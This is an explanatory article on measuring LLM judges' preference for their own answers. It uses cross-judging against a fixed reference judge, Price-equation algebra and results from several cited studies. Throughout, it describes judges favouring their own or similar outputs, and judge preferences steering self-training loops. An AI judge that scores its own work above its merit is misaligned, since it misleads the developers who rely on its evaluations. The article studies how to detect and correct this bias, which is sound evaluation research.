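# Cross-judging with a fixed reference model: separating a judge's self-preference from preferences other judges share

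## Why a judge's preference for its own answers is hard to interpret

A developer can use a large language model as a *judge* by giving it a question with one or more candidate answers and asking for a score, a ranking or a choice. Judges cost much less than human annotators, and developers now use them widely. *BabelJudge* (2026), a tool for auditing judges, lists their use in benchmarks, the collection of preference data for training, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and quality checks on products already in service.

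Developers also use judges to select answers. A judge can pick the best of, say, sixteen answers sampled from one model, or choose the answers used in the next round of training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method in which one model writes the answers and then judges them, so each round of training changes both its answers and its grading.

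In all of these settings, a judge can be given its own answers to evaluate. It often picks them over the alternatives, but it is hard to tell why.

### Judges, authors and pools

The *author* of an answer is the model that wrote it. The *candidate pool* is the set of answers to one prompt from which a judge chooses. For example, if four models, A to D, each summarise the same news article, their four summaries form the pool. If A also chooses among them, it is both the judge and one of the authors.

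The *selection effect* is the mean of some trait among the answers the judge keeps, minus the mean of that trait in the whole pool. If the summaries run to 80, 100, 120 and 140 words, the pool mean is 110, and a judge that keeps only the longest has a selection effect of +30 words. The sign shows the direction of the effect, which here is toward longer summaries. The trait can also be authorship. If A's summary is scored 1 and the other three 0, the pool mean is 0.25. If A keeps its own summary in 40 of 100 such pools, the kept mean is 0.40 and the selection effect is +0.15.

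A judge shows *self-preference* when it favours an answer more than the answer's quality justifies because the answer is its own or resembles its own. For example, A shows self-preference if careful readers find A's and B's summaries equally good but A picks its own in most comparisons.

A log of the judge's choices is enough to compute a selection effect, but it is not enough to determine whether the judge has a self-preference, because that is a claim about why the judge made those choices.

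### Three ways to reach 70%

The simplest pool has one answer by the judge and one by a rival. If the judge picks its own answer on 70 of 100 prompts, the selection effect on authorship is +0.20, because its answers make up 50% of the pool but 70% of its picks. At least three quite different judges would produce that number.

A judge may prefer its own answers because it is biased. If the two models write equally well, an impartial judge would split the pairs about evenly, so the judge's 20 extra picks of its own answers are undeserved.

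Another judge writes the stronger answer in 70 of the 100 pairs and identifies the stronger answer every time. It therefore picks its own answer 70% of the time, even though it has no self-preference. To pick its own answer only 50% of the time, it would have to misjudge at least 20 pairs.

A third judge has a general preference, such as one for long answers, and its own answers are longer in 70 of the pairs. It would have picked the rival's answer in those pairs if that answer had been the longer one. Its choices don't depend on who wrote the answer, though they may not depend on quality either.

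Real judges can combine these. A judge's answers might deserve to win 55 pairs, and the judge might pick them in all 55 and in 15 more where they should have lost. The raw rate can also hide a bias. If a judge's answers deserve to win only 30 pairs but it picks them in 50, it looks even-handed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of judges that grade medical answers, reports an own-answer win rate but warns that this rate mixes response quality with the judge's behaviour. The study adds that a model whose answers rank poorly can still show self-preference.

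*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, each judged the pair's answers. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, while Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. Qwen therefore appears to favor its own answers slightly when compared with Llama, but to underrate them slightly when compared with a panel of three other models, which preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. With 500 prompts, gaps of two points are too small to establish a bias in either direction, but the example shows that the apparent direction of a bias can change with the choice of comparison.

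A judge's preference for its own answers can also reflect both bias and merit. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate *legitimate* self-preference, where the judge's own answer is right and the other wrong, from *harmful* self-preference, where the judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one. (Only the harmful kind is self-preference in the sense defined above.) On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it picked its own answer, but it also picked its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong. Both figures are possible because its own answer was seldom the wrong one.

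The third explanation, a general taste, has received less attention than the other two, but there is good evidence that it matters. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between a product description written by a person and one written by a model. Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed their data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. All five judges, including GPT-4 itself, chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, so GPT-4's strong preference for its own descriptions is not enough to show self-preference. After removing the preference that all the judges shared, Żatuchin detected no remaining preference for a judge's own text.

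People chose the same GPT-4 descriptions only 36% of the time, so agreement among the models is poor evidence that the descriptions were better, at least by human readers' standards. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, an interest the paper declares. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier. The counts behind the analysis are public, though, so anyone can recompute it.

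Preferences also differ between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a bias toward longer responses in all but one, Skywork. If Skywork's choices served as the standard, each of the other three would appear unusually biased toward length, even though they would look normal compared with each other. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measures length bias and self-preference separately. Its length-bias figure is the judge's preference for the longer response minus the human annotators' preference for it. Its self-preference figure is the judge's excess preference for a related model, relative to the human labels, minus the same excess measured in six control judges.

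### The 2024 study and the objection to it

Much of the current discussion goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). In that study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two standard datasets that include a human summary of each article. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. In a second version, the judge rated one summary at a time from one to five.

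The paired version needed a correction for position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When the experimenters swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58%, and Llama 2 in 89%. So they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the judge's confidence.

All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over the human ones. Because better quality might explain this, Panickssery and colleagues recruited 20 annotators to compare the models' summaries. The annotators preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 in 57% of comparisons, GPT-4 to Llama 2 in 63%, and GPT-3.5 to Llama 2 in 58%. The models, especially GPT-4, favoured their own summaries by much wider margins, and Panickssery and colleagues concluded that the self-preference was out of proportion to the differences in quality.

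Comparing GPT-4's score with the annotators' win rate was a sensible check, but it is weaker than it looks, because part of the gap could come from noisy annotators and mismatched scales. When annotators disagree among themselves, their pooled win rate moves toward 50% even if one summary is better. GPT-4's score was an average of output probabilities rather than a count of votes.

The study's larger claim was that self-preference may be caused by *self-recognition*, a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at self-recognition, and self-preference rose and fell with it roughly linearly. They also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail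 or for Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. They used "self" only to mean that the same underlying model had produced the text, and did not claim that a model has any notion of itself.

A reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* suggests that a judge can favour its own answers without recognising them. To grade an answer, the judge in effect works out its own and compares the two. Two runs of one model agree more often than runs of two different models, so the judge will mark its own earlier answer correct more often. The credit is deserved if that answer is right, but if it is wrong, this still counts as self-preference as defined here, because the judge has credited resemblance rather than quality.

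Chen, Wang and colleagues argued that the usual measure of self-preference, a judge's scores for its own answers minus its scores for other models' answers, rises whenever the judge writes well, whether or not it is biased. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which a model beats a much weaker rival every time. The model may be correct to prefer itself every time, but the usual measure would give it the highest possible score for narcissism. They add that if a judge cannot solve a problem, it may also judge answers to that problem badly, and some of its votes for its own wrong answer may be little better than guesses. Estimates that adjust for answer quality and these guesses are mostly smaller than the unadjusted ones.

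### When the judge wrote every answer

The examples so far use a *mixed-author pool*, in which the judge compares its own answers with answers by other models. The trait of interest is who wrote each answer.

In a *single-author pool*, one model writes all the candidates. In the case that matters here, the same model also judges them. Every answer then scores 1 for "written by the judge", so the pool mean and the kept mean are both 1, and the selection effect on authorship is zero whichever answers the judge keeps. Any selection effect must be on some other trait.

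*value dynamics*, a project report on the forum LessWrong, describes small models that were fine-tuned to favour risky gambles and then run through a loop. In each round, the model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept two, and the kept answers became the next training data. The trait measured was whether an answer took the gamble. If three of the six answers gamble, the pool mean is 0.5. If both kept answers gamble, their mean is 1, so the selection effect is +0.5. Population geneticists call this quantity a selection differential. The project varied the judge from run to run, and a model can judge its own answers.

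When the judge wrote all the answers, only the "resembles its own" half of the definition of self-preference applies. Chen, Wei and colleagues mention this wider sense, a tendency to favour outputs similar to one's own, in a footnote, but set it aside to study the simpler case. Six answers sampled from one model still differ, and some are closer than others to the model's usual style or to the values it tends to act on. If a model trained to favour risk keeps the gambling answers, it may be favouring its own values.

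But the other explanations are possible here too. The gamble might have the higher expected payoff, which would make the answers recommending it better. Or those answers might sound more decisive, and most judges might prefer a decisive answer whatever it recommends. These explanations are harder to separate when all the answers come from a single author, because the experimenter can't test how the judge treats another author's text.

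A judge can overrate answers even when all the candidates are its own. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Ministral-3-8B judged 16 of its own answers to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. Compared with the correct results, its verdicts overstated how good the selected answers were.

### What turns on the explanation

The explanation for a judge's preference for its own answers can determine which model leads a leaderboard. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models on 178 scientific requests from real users and had three models score the results out of ten. Two of the judges were also contestants. One of them, gpt-5.6-sol, was the only judge to rank itself first, while the other two put claude-opus-5 on top. After an adjustment for each judge's overall strictness, gpt-5.6-sol still gave its own work 0.83 extra points, about twice the gap between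 first and second place in the pooled table. The leader changes if those points are bias, but may not if they reflect merits that the other judges missed. No person scored any of the runs, so the study has no outside measure to distinguish between these explanations. Brueckner and colleagues, who all work for the company whose users supplied the requests, call the top of the table unresolved.

A judge's preferences matter more in training, because the answers it chooses shape the model. In the *value dynamics* project, after each round of training, the model's inclination to gamble moved close to the average of the answers the judge had kept. A judge's preference can therefore become the model's behaviour, even if it is a poor guide to quality. In *RSI Arena* (2026), where AI agents trained chat assistants with little human help, one agent chose its prompts and model versions with an automated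 scorer. By the agent's own measurement, the scorer predicted human votes about as well as answer length did.

The remedy also depends on the cause. If the judge is biased toward its own answers, the obvious step is to change the judge, and Brueckner and colleagues recommend keeping contestants off the panel or outnumbering them with neutral judges. If the judge's answers really are better, replacing it with a weaker but uninvolved judge could make the results worse. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models which solve more problems also judge them more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across three kinds of task. If the cause is a taste that most models share, a new judge will probably have it too, so the developer would do better to control directly for the trait they favor, for instance by matching answers on length, or to bring in human ratings.

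## Splitting a selection effect with a fixed reference judge

When a judge favours its own answers, a developer can give the same candidate pools to a second judge and measure how strongly it favours those answers too. Giving identical candidates to two or more judges is called *cross-judging*. The second judge is the *reference judge*, a model whose version, prompt and settings the developer holds fixed. If these changed between tests, the comparison would change even if the tested judge behaved the same way.

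### The shared part and the remainder

Call the tested judge J and the reference judge R. Both read the same pool and keep the same number of answers. D_J is J's selection effect on a given trait, and D_R is R's. Then:

D_J = D_R + (D_J − D_R)

D_R is the *shared preference*, and D_J − D_R is the *judge-specific remainder*. The equation holds for any numbers because it only adds and subtracts D_R, so what we can learn from it depends entirely on the choice of R. The remainder equals the trait's mean among J's kept answers minus its mean among R's, because the pool mean cancels.

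For example, suppose J and R each judge 100 pools of four answers, two written by J and two by other models, and keep two answers per pool. The trait is "J wrote it", so its mean in each pool is 0.50. J keeps 200 answers, of which 160 (0.80) are its own, so D_J = +0.30. R also keeps 200, of which 130 (0.65) are J's, so D_R = +0.15. The remainder is +0.15, so R shares half of J's preference for J's answers.

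With a different reference that keeps 110 of J's answers (55%), the shared preference falls to +0.05 and the remainder rises to +0.25, although J's choices are the same. Neither split is the true one, since each depends on the reference. The first split shows that J keeps its own answers 15 percentage points more often than R does, but it doesn't show that J's self-preference is 15 points. A remainder therefore means little unless its author names the reference.

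The word "shared" means only that R has the same preference, and R can be wrong too.

### What the signs permit

The remainder can be negative even when J favours its own answers. If J keeps 60% of its own answers in these pools and R keeps 75% of them, then D_J = +0.10, D_R = +0.25 and the remainder is −0.15. J's log alone would look like mild self-preference, even though J keeps its own answers less often than R does. This could be because J undervalues those answers or because R overvalues them.

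The table gives the main combinations for pools in which J wrote half the answers. A zero means the effect is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

| D_J | D_R | Remainder | Share of kept answers written by J (J's picks, R's picks) | What one may say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 80%, 65% | J favours its own answers, and does so more than R |
| + | + | 0 | 65%, 65% | J favours its own answers about as much as R does |
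| + | + | − | 60%, 75% | J favours its own answers, but less than R does |
| + | − | + | 60%, 45% | J favours its own answers and R selects against them |
| 0 | − | + | 50%, 30% | J looks even-handed, but keeps its own answers more often than R does |
| − | − | + | 35%, 20% | J selects against its own answers, but less strongly than R does |
| − | + | − | 40%, 60% | J selects against its own answers and R favours them |

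None of the rows shows whether J is biased or fair. Reporting the shared part as a percentage of J's total preference is unwise, since that figure would be 250% in the third row.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* gives real examples of several rows. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For every answer, the study subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. The difference is a judge-specific remainder in rank positions, with the seven-judge average as the reference. The remainder was positive for all eight models and averaged 1.22 positions.

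The published figures are enough to recover the full split. The middle rank in a list of eight is 4.5, and an answer's rank is one plus the number of answers above it, so a judge's win rate for its own answers converts directly into a mean rank. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, which gives a mean rank of about 1.04, or 3.46 positions better than the middle. The same calculation for four of the judges gives:

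| Judge | Own ranking, relative to the middle (D_J) | Outside judges' ranking, relative to the middle (D_R) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +3.46 | +2.49 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.77 | −0.17 | +2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.69 | +0.04 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | −2.18 | −2.50 | +0.32 |

Opus 5 has the most lopsided record of the four, but the other judges share most of its preference. GPT-5.6 Sol differs because it places its own answers near the top, while the outside judges place them slightly below the middle. Qwen 3.8 27B ranks its own answers near the bottom, with a win rate of 18.8%, but it still shows some self-preference because the outside judges rank those answers even lower.

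Part of Opus 5's +0.97 remainder may come from the other judges' favouritism, because an outside judge that lifts its own answer to the top also pushes Opus 5's answer down a place. The reference also differs slightly between rows, because each row has a different set of seven outside judges.

A judge's measured self-preference can be negative on one measure and positive on another. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, on a scale from zero to five, yet it ranked those answers above 93.7% of competitors, and its remainder in ranks was +2.22. A judge that marks every answer strictly can produce this pattern. That strictness doesn't change a selection effect, which depends only on which answers the judge prefers within the pool.

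The raw gap between a judge's scores for its own answers and for other models' answers can also mislead. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each pick 20 story constraints, such as a character or an event, from a list of 200, and repeat the task 30 times. All ten models then scored the 300 sets from one to seven. The gap between a judge's mean score for its own sets and for the others ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But nearly every judge scored Kimi's sets among the highest, and models that selected poorly got low scores from most judges, including themselves. Much of the gap in both directions therefore reflects preferences the judges share. After adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that barely varied their scores, Chae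 and colleagues estimated that judges favored their own sets by an average of 0.003 points.

### Why both judges need the same pool

It is tempting to take D_J from one experiment and D_R from another, particularly when someone has already published a figure for R. If the experiments used pools 1 and 2, the difference between the two effects is:

D_J(1) − D_R(2) = [D_J(1) − D_R(1)] + [D_R(1) − D_R(2)]

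The first bracket is the remainder. The second is the change in R's effect from one pool to the other, which does not depend on J's judgments. In the earlier example, R kept 65% of J's answers. If J's rivals in the second pool are stronger, R might keep only 45% there, and D_R would be −0.05. The developer would then report a remainder of +0.35 instead of +0.15.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* criticizes earlier studies for varying the set of models under evaluation, which left them without a consistent comparison across judges. In its own experiments, every judge evaluated the same set.

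The two judges must also keep the same number of answers. A judge that keeps the whole pool has a selection effect of zero whatever its preferences, and a judge that keeps only its top answer usually has a larger effect than one that keeps its top three.

### Intensity, correlation and spread

Evolutionary biologists have a formula for how much the pool itself contributes to a selection effect. It starts from the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait differs between two collections. In *The Price Equation Since Price*, Mann (2025) retells an example by George Price, who devised the equation. A shopper picks the good apples from a grocer's stock, so the average quality is higher in the basket than in the shop. A judge selects from a candidate pool in the same way.

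Let z be the trait value of an answer, n the number of answers in the pool and k the number the judge keeps. Give each kept answer a weight w = n/k and every other answer a weight of 0, so that the weights average 1. The Price equation is then:

change in mean = cov(w, z) + mean of (w × change in z)

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives this from the definitions alone and stresses that it is an identity, not a prediction. The second term covers changes in the items themselves, such as apples bruised by the shopper's handling or answers rewritten by a developer after selection. A judge that only picks answers doesn't change them, so the term is zero and D = cov(w, z). Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, use the same reduced form for a single episode of natural selection and call it the Robertson–Price identity.

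We can check this with the four summaries from the previous section, which have 80, 100, 120 and 140 words. If the judge keeps only the longest summary, that summary has a weight of 4 and the others have a weight of 0. The mean of w × z is 4 × 140 / 4 = 140. Subtracting the pool mean of 110 gives +30 words, as before.

D is a covariance, so it equals the correlation between w and z multiplied by their standard deviations. In the pools where J wrote two of the four answers and kept two, the standard deviations of w and z are 1 and 0.5. J's effect of +0.30 therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 between an answer being J's own and J keeping it. For R the correlation is 0.3.

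Most judges give scores, and the developer keeps the highest, so a version of the formula that includes the scores is useful. Animal breeders have one for a similar problem. They select animals on something they can measure, such as weight, and want to know how much of the advantage will pass to the offspring. Their basic rule, the breeder's equation, is R = h²S, where R is the response in the next generation (not the reference judge), h² is the heritability of the trait, and S is the selection differential. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter, also gives a version based on *selection intensity*, the selection differential divided by the trait's standard deviation.

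The same reasoning works for a judge if the trait rises or falls with the judge's score along a straight line. Let r be the correlation between score and trait, and s the standard deviation of the trait in the pool. An answer whose score is one standard deviation above average will, on average, be r standard deviations above average on the trait. If the kept answers average i standard deviations above the mean score, then:

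D ≈ i × r × s

This is intensity times correlation times spread. The intensity depends mainly on how many answers the developer keeps. Among six scores from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the second highest 0.64, so keeping two gives an intensity of about 0.95. Keeping one gives 1.27 and keeping three gives 0.70. The selection-loop experiment with risk-seeking models kept two answers of six and multiplied only spread and correlation. Leaving out the intensity changes the product little because 0.95 is close to 1.

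Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with answer length, and the answers in a pool have a standard deviation of 40 words. Keeping the two highest-scoring answers of six gives a selection effect of about 0.95 × 0.5 × 40 = 19 words. In a pool with a standard deviation of 10 words, the same correlation gives an effect of just under 5 words. If the developer had tested J on the first pool and R on the second, two judges with the same preference for length would have appeared to differ by 14 words.

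*Short-term Changes in the Mean* has a similar example. Keeping the top 5% of a population gives a selection differential of 2.06 standard deviations, and keeping the top 25% gives 1.27. But a population selected at 25% can still have the larger differential in absolute units if its standard deviation is large enough.

When both judges choose from the same pool and keep the same number of answers, s is identical and i is roughly so. The remainder is then:

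D_J − D_R ≈ i × s × (r_J − r_R)

The remainder's sign thus depends only on the two correlations, but its size also depends on the spread. With correlations of 0.6 and 0.3, the remainder is about 11 words in the wide pool and 3 in the narrow one. To compare remainders across pools, a developer should divide each by i × s or report the correlations instead.

The intensity can differ between judges if one gives many tied scores. The two judges that Chae and colleagues left out had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. Picking the top two of six from such scores would often mean choosing arbitrarily among ties.

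The straight-line assumption can also fail. A judge that prefers moderate length might keep the 100- and 120-word summaries from the four above. Their mean is 110 words, the same as the pool's, so the selection effect on length is zero despite the judge's strong preference. Gardner points out that the covariance form doesn't require linearity, and it correctly gives zero here, but the mean doesn't detect this kind of preference.

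Mann points out more generally that selection changes distributions as well as averages, and derives a version of the Price equation that tracks the share of each category. This version works well for authorship, with each model as a category. If four models each wrote a quarter of the answers, and the set J keeps is 40% its own and 30%, 20% and 10% the others', selection changes their shares by +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. The developer can then see which models lose share when J favours itself.

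### Self-preference and general taste in the remainder

A selection effect on a trait does not show that the trait caused the selection. Hajduk and colleagues studied superb fairy-wrens, a small Australian bird, over 26 breeding seasons. They found that heavier nestlings were more likely to survive their first weeks out of the nest, but found no evidence of a matching genetic link between mass and survival. Mass and survival also rose and fell together within and between years, which suggests that something other than mass caused the differences in survival.

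Authorship raises the same difficulty, because one author's answers differ from other answers in many ways. Suppose J writes a lot of bulleted lists and likes them more than R does. J will keep more of J's answers than R will, so the remainder will be positive even if J likes bullets just as much in other authors' answers. This is a *general taste*, like the preference for long answers in the previous section. Subtracting D_R removes only as much of that taste as R shares. The remainder can contain J's self-preference, the difference between the two judges' general tastes, or both.

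The remainder can also include a difference in judging skill. If J catches errors that R misses, and J's answers have fewer errors, J will have a good reason to keep more of its own answers than R does. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* argues that differences in answer quality cancel out when every judge ranks the same answer, but that would be true if all judges noticed quality equally well.

One way to separate self-preference from general taste is to repeat the comparison with another author. Let K be a model that uses bullets about as often as J does. The developer puts K's answers in place of J's, leaves the rival answers alone, and has both judges choose again. Suppose J now keeps 70% K's answers and R keeps 60%. The effects are +0.20 and +0.10, and the remainder is +0.10. J wrote none of these answers, so that remainder can't come from J favouring answers because it wrote them. Subtracting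 it from the remainder in the original pools gives:

(0.30 − 0.15) − (0.20 − 0.10) = +0.05

If J's preference for bullets, relative to R's, adds the same amount in both sets of pools, it cancels out, and the estimate of self-preference is +0.05. Using R in both sets also cancels out differences in answer quality that affect both judges equally. For example, if K's answers are worse than J's, both judges would keep fewer of them.

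The method extends to pools in which one model wrote every answer. If the trait is whether an answer recommends a gamble, the developer compares the remainder on pools J wrote with the remainder on pools K wrote, after dividing each by the trait's standard deviation in those pools. Suppose the remainder is +0.20 on J's pools, where the trait has a standard deviation of 0.5, and +0.10 on K's, where it is 0.25. Both divisions give 0.4, so there is no sign that J treats its own gambling answers differently. Without the division, the difference of +0.10 between the remainders would look like an extra preference for gambling in J's own answers.

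Roytburg and colleagues use a related subtraction with a single judge. They define self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. To estimate it, they choose a second model of similar ability, take the questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and measure how much more often the judge favours its own wrong answers than the second model's. This removes votes that the judge would cast for any wrong answer to a hard question. But if the judge's wrong answers are more plausible than the second model's, the estimate will still include the effect of that difference. A reference judge that assessed both sets of wrong answers would help, since it would probably also find the first judge's answers more plausible.

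All of these subtractions assume that taste acts equally on J's answers and K's, but there is evidence against this for length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges generally preferred longer answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a remainder 0.54 positions smaller on single medical questions, but 0.24 to 0.33 positions larger in simulated consultations. If K's answers are longer or shorter than J's, some of the effect of length will remain after the subtraction, in a direction that is hard to predict. The developer can reduce this problem by choosing K's answers to match J's in length.

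The subtraction can also fail when J already ranks its own answers near the top. Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, so any further preference for them would barely change the ranking. A preference for K's answers could raise their ranking more, which would make the estimate of self-preference too low.

The hardest problem is deciding how closely K should resemble J. If K's answers are very different from J's, they may lack the features J favours, and the subtraction will then leave J's general preference for those features in the estimate. If they are very similar, J may favour them because they resemble its own, and the subtraction will then remove some of the self-preference the developer wanted to measure. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of how judges treat models from their own developer, cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that function similarly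 to themselves. Trying several substitutes, some closely related to J and some not, would at least show how much the estimate depends on the choice.

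## Running the comparison: pools, prompts, scoring and statistics

The remainder D_J − D_R measures a difference in preference only if the tested judge J and the reference judge R differ in nothing else. They can also differ in the answers they see, the wording of their instructions, the order of the candidates and the model version behind a product name. Most of the work in cross-judging is keeping these equal. The steps below are in the order a developer should take them, because a mistake in the pool is hard to fix once judging has begun.

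### Building the pool

The developer should start with prompts that neither judge wrote. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write passages in languages with little online text, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated the passages into English, and an independent metric scored the translations. Each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 positions higher, in a field of three, on its own passages than on the other models' passages. When the model that wrote the passages also scored the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 positions. One cause was that Gemini's passages often repeated the same phrases, and models translated their own garbled passages better than the other models did.

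A reference judge doesn't correct for prompts written by J. J's answers to its own prompts may really be better, and R will probably prefer them too. The shared preference will then rise while the remainder barely moves. The developer might conclude that J writes strong answers in general, when it does so only for its own prompts. Using requests from real users or test sets written by people avoids this.

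The next step is to generate every answer once and save it. Ayyagari (2026) did this with ten models' answers in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the judging. It helps to check that the answers are complete before freezing the pool. Ayyagari's 2,048-token limit cut off some of the longer answers, and the disagreements between judges were sensitive to those cuts.

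J should not filter the pool before the comparison. Suppose each pool starts with eight answers, four of them J's, and each judge keeps two. On average, 80% of J's picks and 65% of R's picks are J's answers, so the effects are +0.30 and +0.15, and the remainder (J's effect minus R's) is +0.15. Now suppose J first discards the four answers it likes least, and 70% of the survivors are J's. J's top two are the same as before, but its share of the pool has risen from 50% to 70%, so its effect falls to +0.10. If 75% of R's picks from the filtered pool are J's, the remainder falls to +0.05. J still favors its own answers as much as before, but the comparison misses the part of that preference that J applied when filtering. A fixed rule such as "drop empty answers" is safe if the developer applies it before either judge sees the pool.

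Finally, the developer should remove the authors' names, including any place where a model names itself in its answer. The effect of a name is hard to predict. In the 2024 summarisation study, swapping the labels reversed GPT-4's preference on one dataset. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports a much smaller effect in the other direction. On 200 medical questions, showing the names reduced average self-preference from 1.24 rank positions to 1.15.

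### Giving both judges the same task

Both judges need the same instructions, word for word. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges two wordings of the same request on 880 items. They also repeated each wording to measure how often a judge changed its verdict when the wording stayed the same. Rewording changed verdicts more often than repetition did on all four tasks, and the effect was largest when judges rated summaries from one to five.

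The rating scale also affects scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four scales, then converted all the ratings to a range of one to seven. Changing the scale alone moved a judge's average deviation from human ratings by up to 0.93 points. If J and R used different scales, part of the gap between their scores could come from the scales rather than the judges.

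Judges cannot always be run with identical settings. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. Three of the judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, did not accept a temperature setting, which controls randomness in a model's output. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, and Opus with a little reasoning. Luna agreed least with the human votes, and Han and Kim could not tell whether the model or the setting was the cause. The remainder from such a comparison therefore reflects both the model and its settings.

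Position bias differs in strength between judges, so showing both judges the answers in the same single order does not cancel it. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three judges on pairs of summaries shown in both orders. Among the pairs where order affected the verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary both times in 794 of 908 cases and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, and chose the second summary both times in 68 and the first both times in 38. If J's answers always came second, Haiku would appear to favour them whoever had written them, and subtracting DeepSeek's result would remove only a little of that apparent preference.

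Both judges should see each pair in both orders. For longer lists, the developer can rotate the answers so that each one appears equally often in each position. Rotation evens out the average advantage of a position but may leave individual choices unstable. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) found that equal exposure across positions did not necessarily make a model's pairwise preferences consistent.

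Judges that score one answer at a time can also have position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order in which a five-point rubric listed its scores and found that different judges favoured different positions.

When the two orders give different winners, averaging them is the safer way to compare two judges. Suppose J picks its own answer in both orders on 50 of 100 prompts, in one order on 30 and in neither on 20. R picks J's answer in both orders on 60 prompts, in one on 10 and in neither on 30. Averaging the orders gives 65% for both judges, so the remainder is zero. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts a preference only if the judge picks the answer in both orders. Under that rule J scores 50% and R 60%, so J seems to favour J's answers less than R does, when it is only less consistent. This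 is less of a problem in that study, which applies the rule to a single judge's treatment of its own and other models' answers.

**Versions.** A provider can put a new model behind an old name, so R's name is not enough to identify it. When Ayyagari replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, about 5 of 45 pairs of models changed order on one benchmark. The developer should use a dated version where one exists and run both judges close together in time. The developer should also save every raw verdict, because versions can be withdrawn. During Ayyagari's study, the provider withdrew an older Gemini model that was due to be tested.

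### Three measures in one medical study

Selection effects use only the judge's picks, but most judges can also give scores and full rankings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* collected both. Each judge first scored the eight medical answers to a question from zero to five on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked them. The ranking did not have to follow the scores.

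The study reports three measures of self-preference. The *rank shift* is the remainder described earlier, measured in rank positions, with the seven outside judges as the reference. The *score shift* is the judge's score for its own answer minus the outside judges' average score for it. The *own-answer win rate* is the share of competing answers that the judge ranks below its own.

| Judge | Rank shift | Score shift | Own-answer win rate |
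|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

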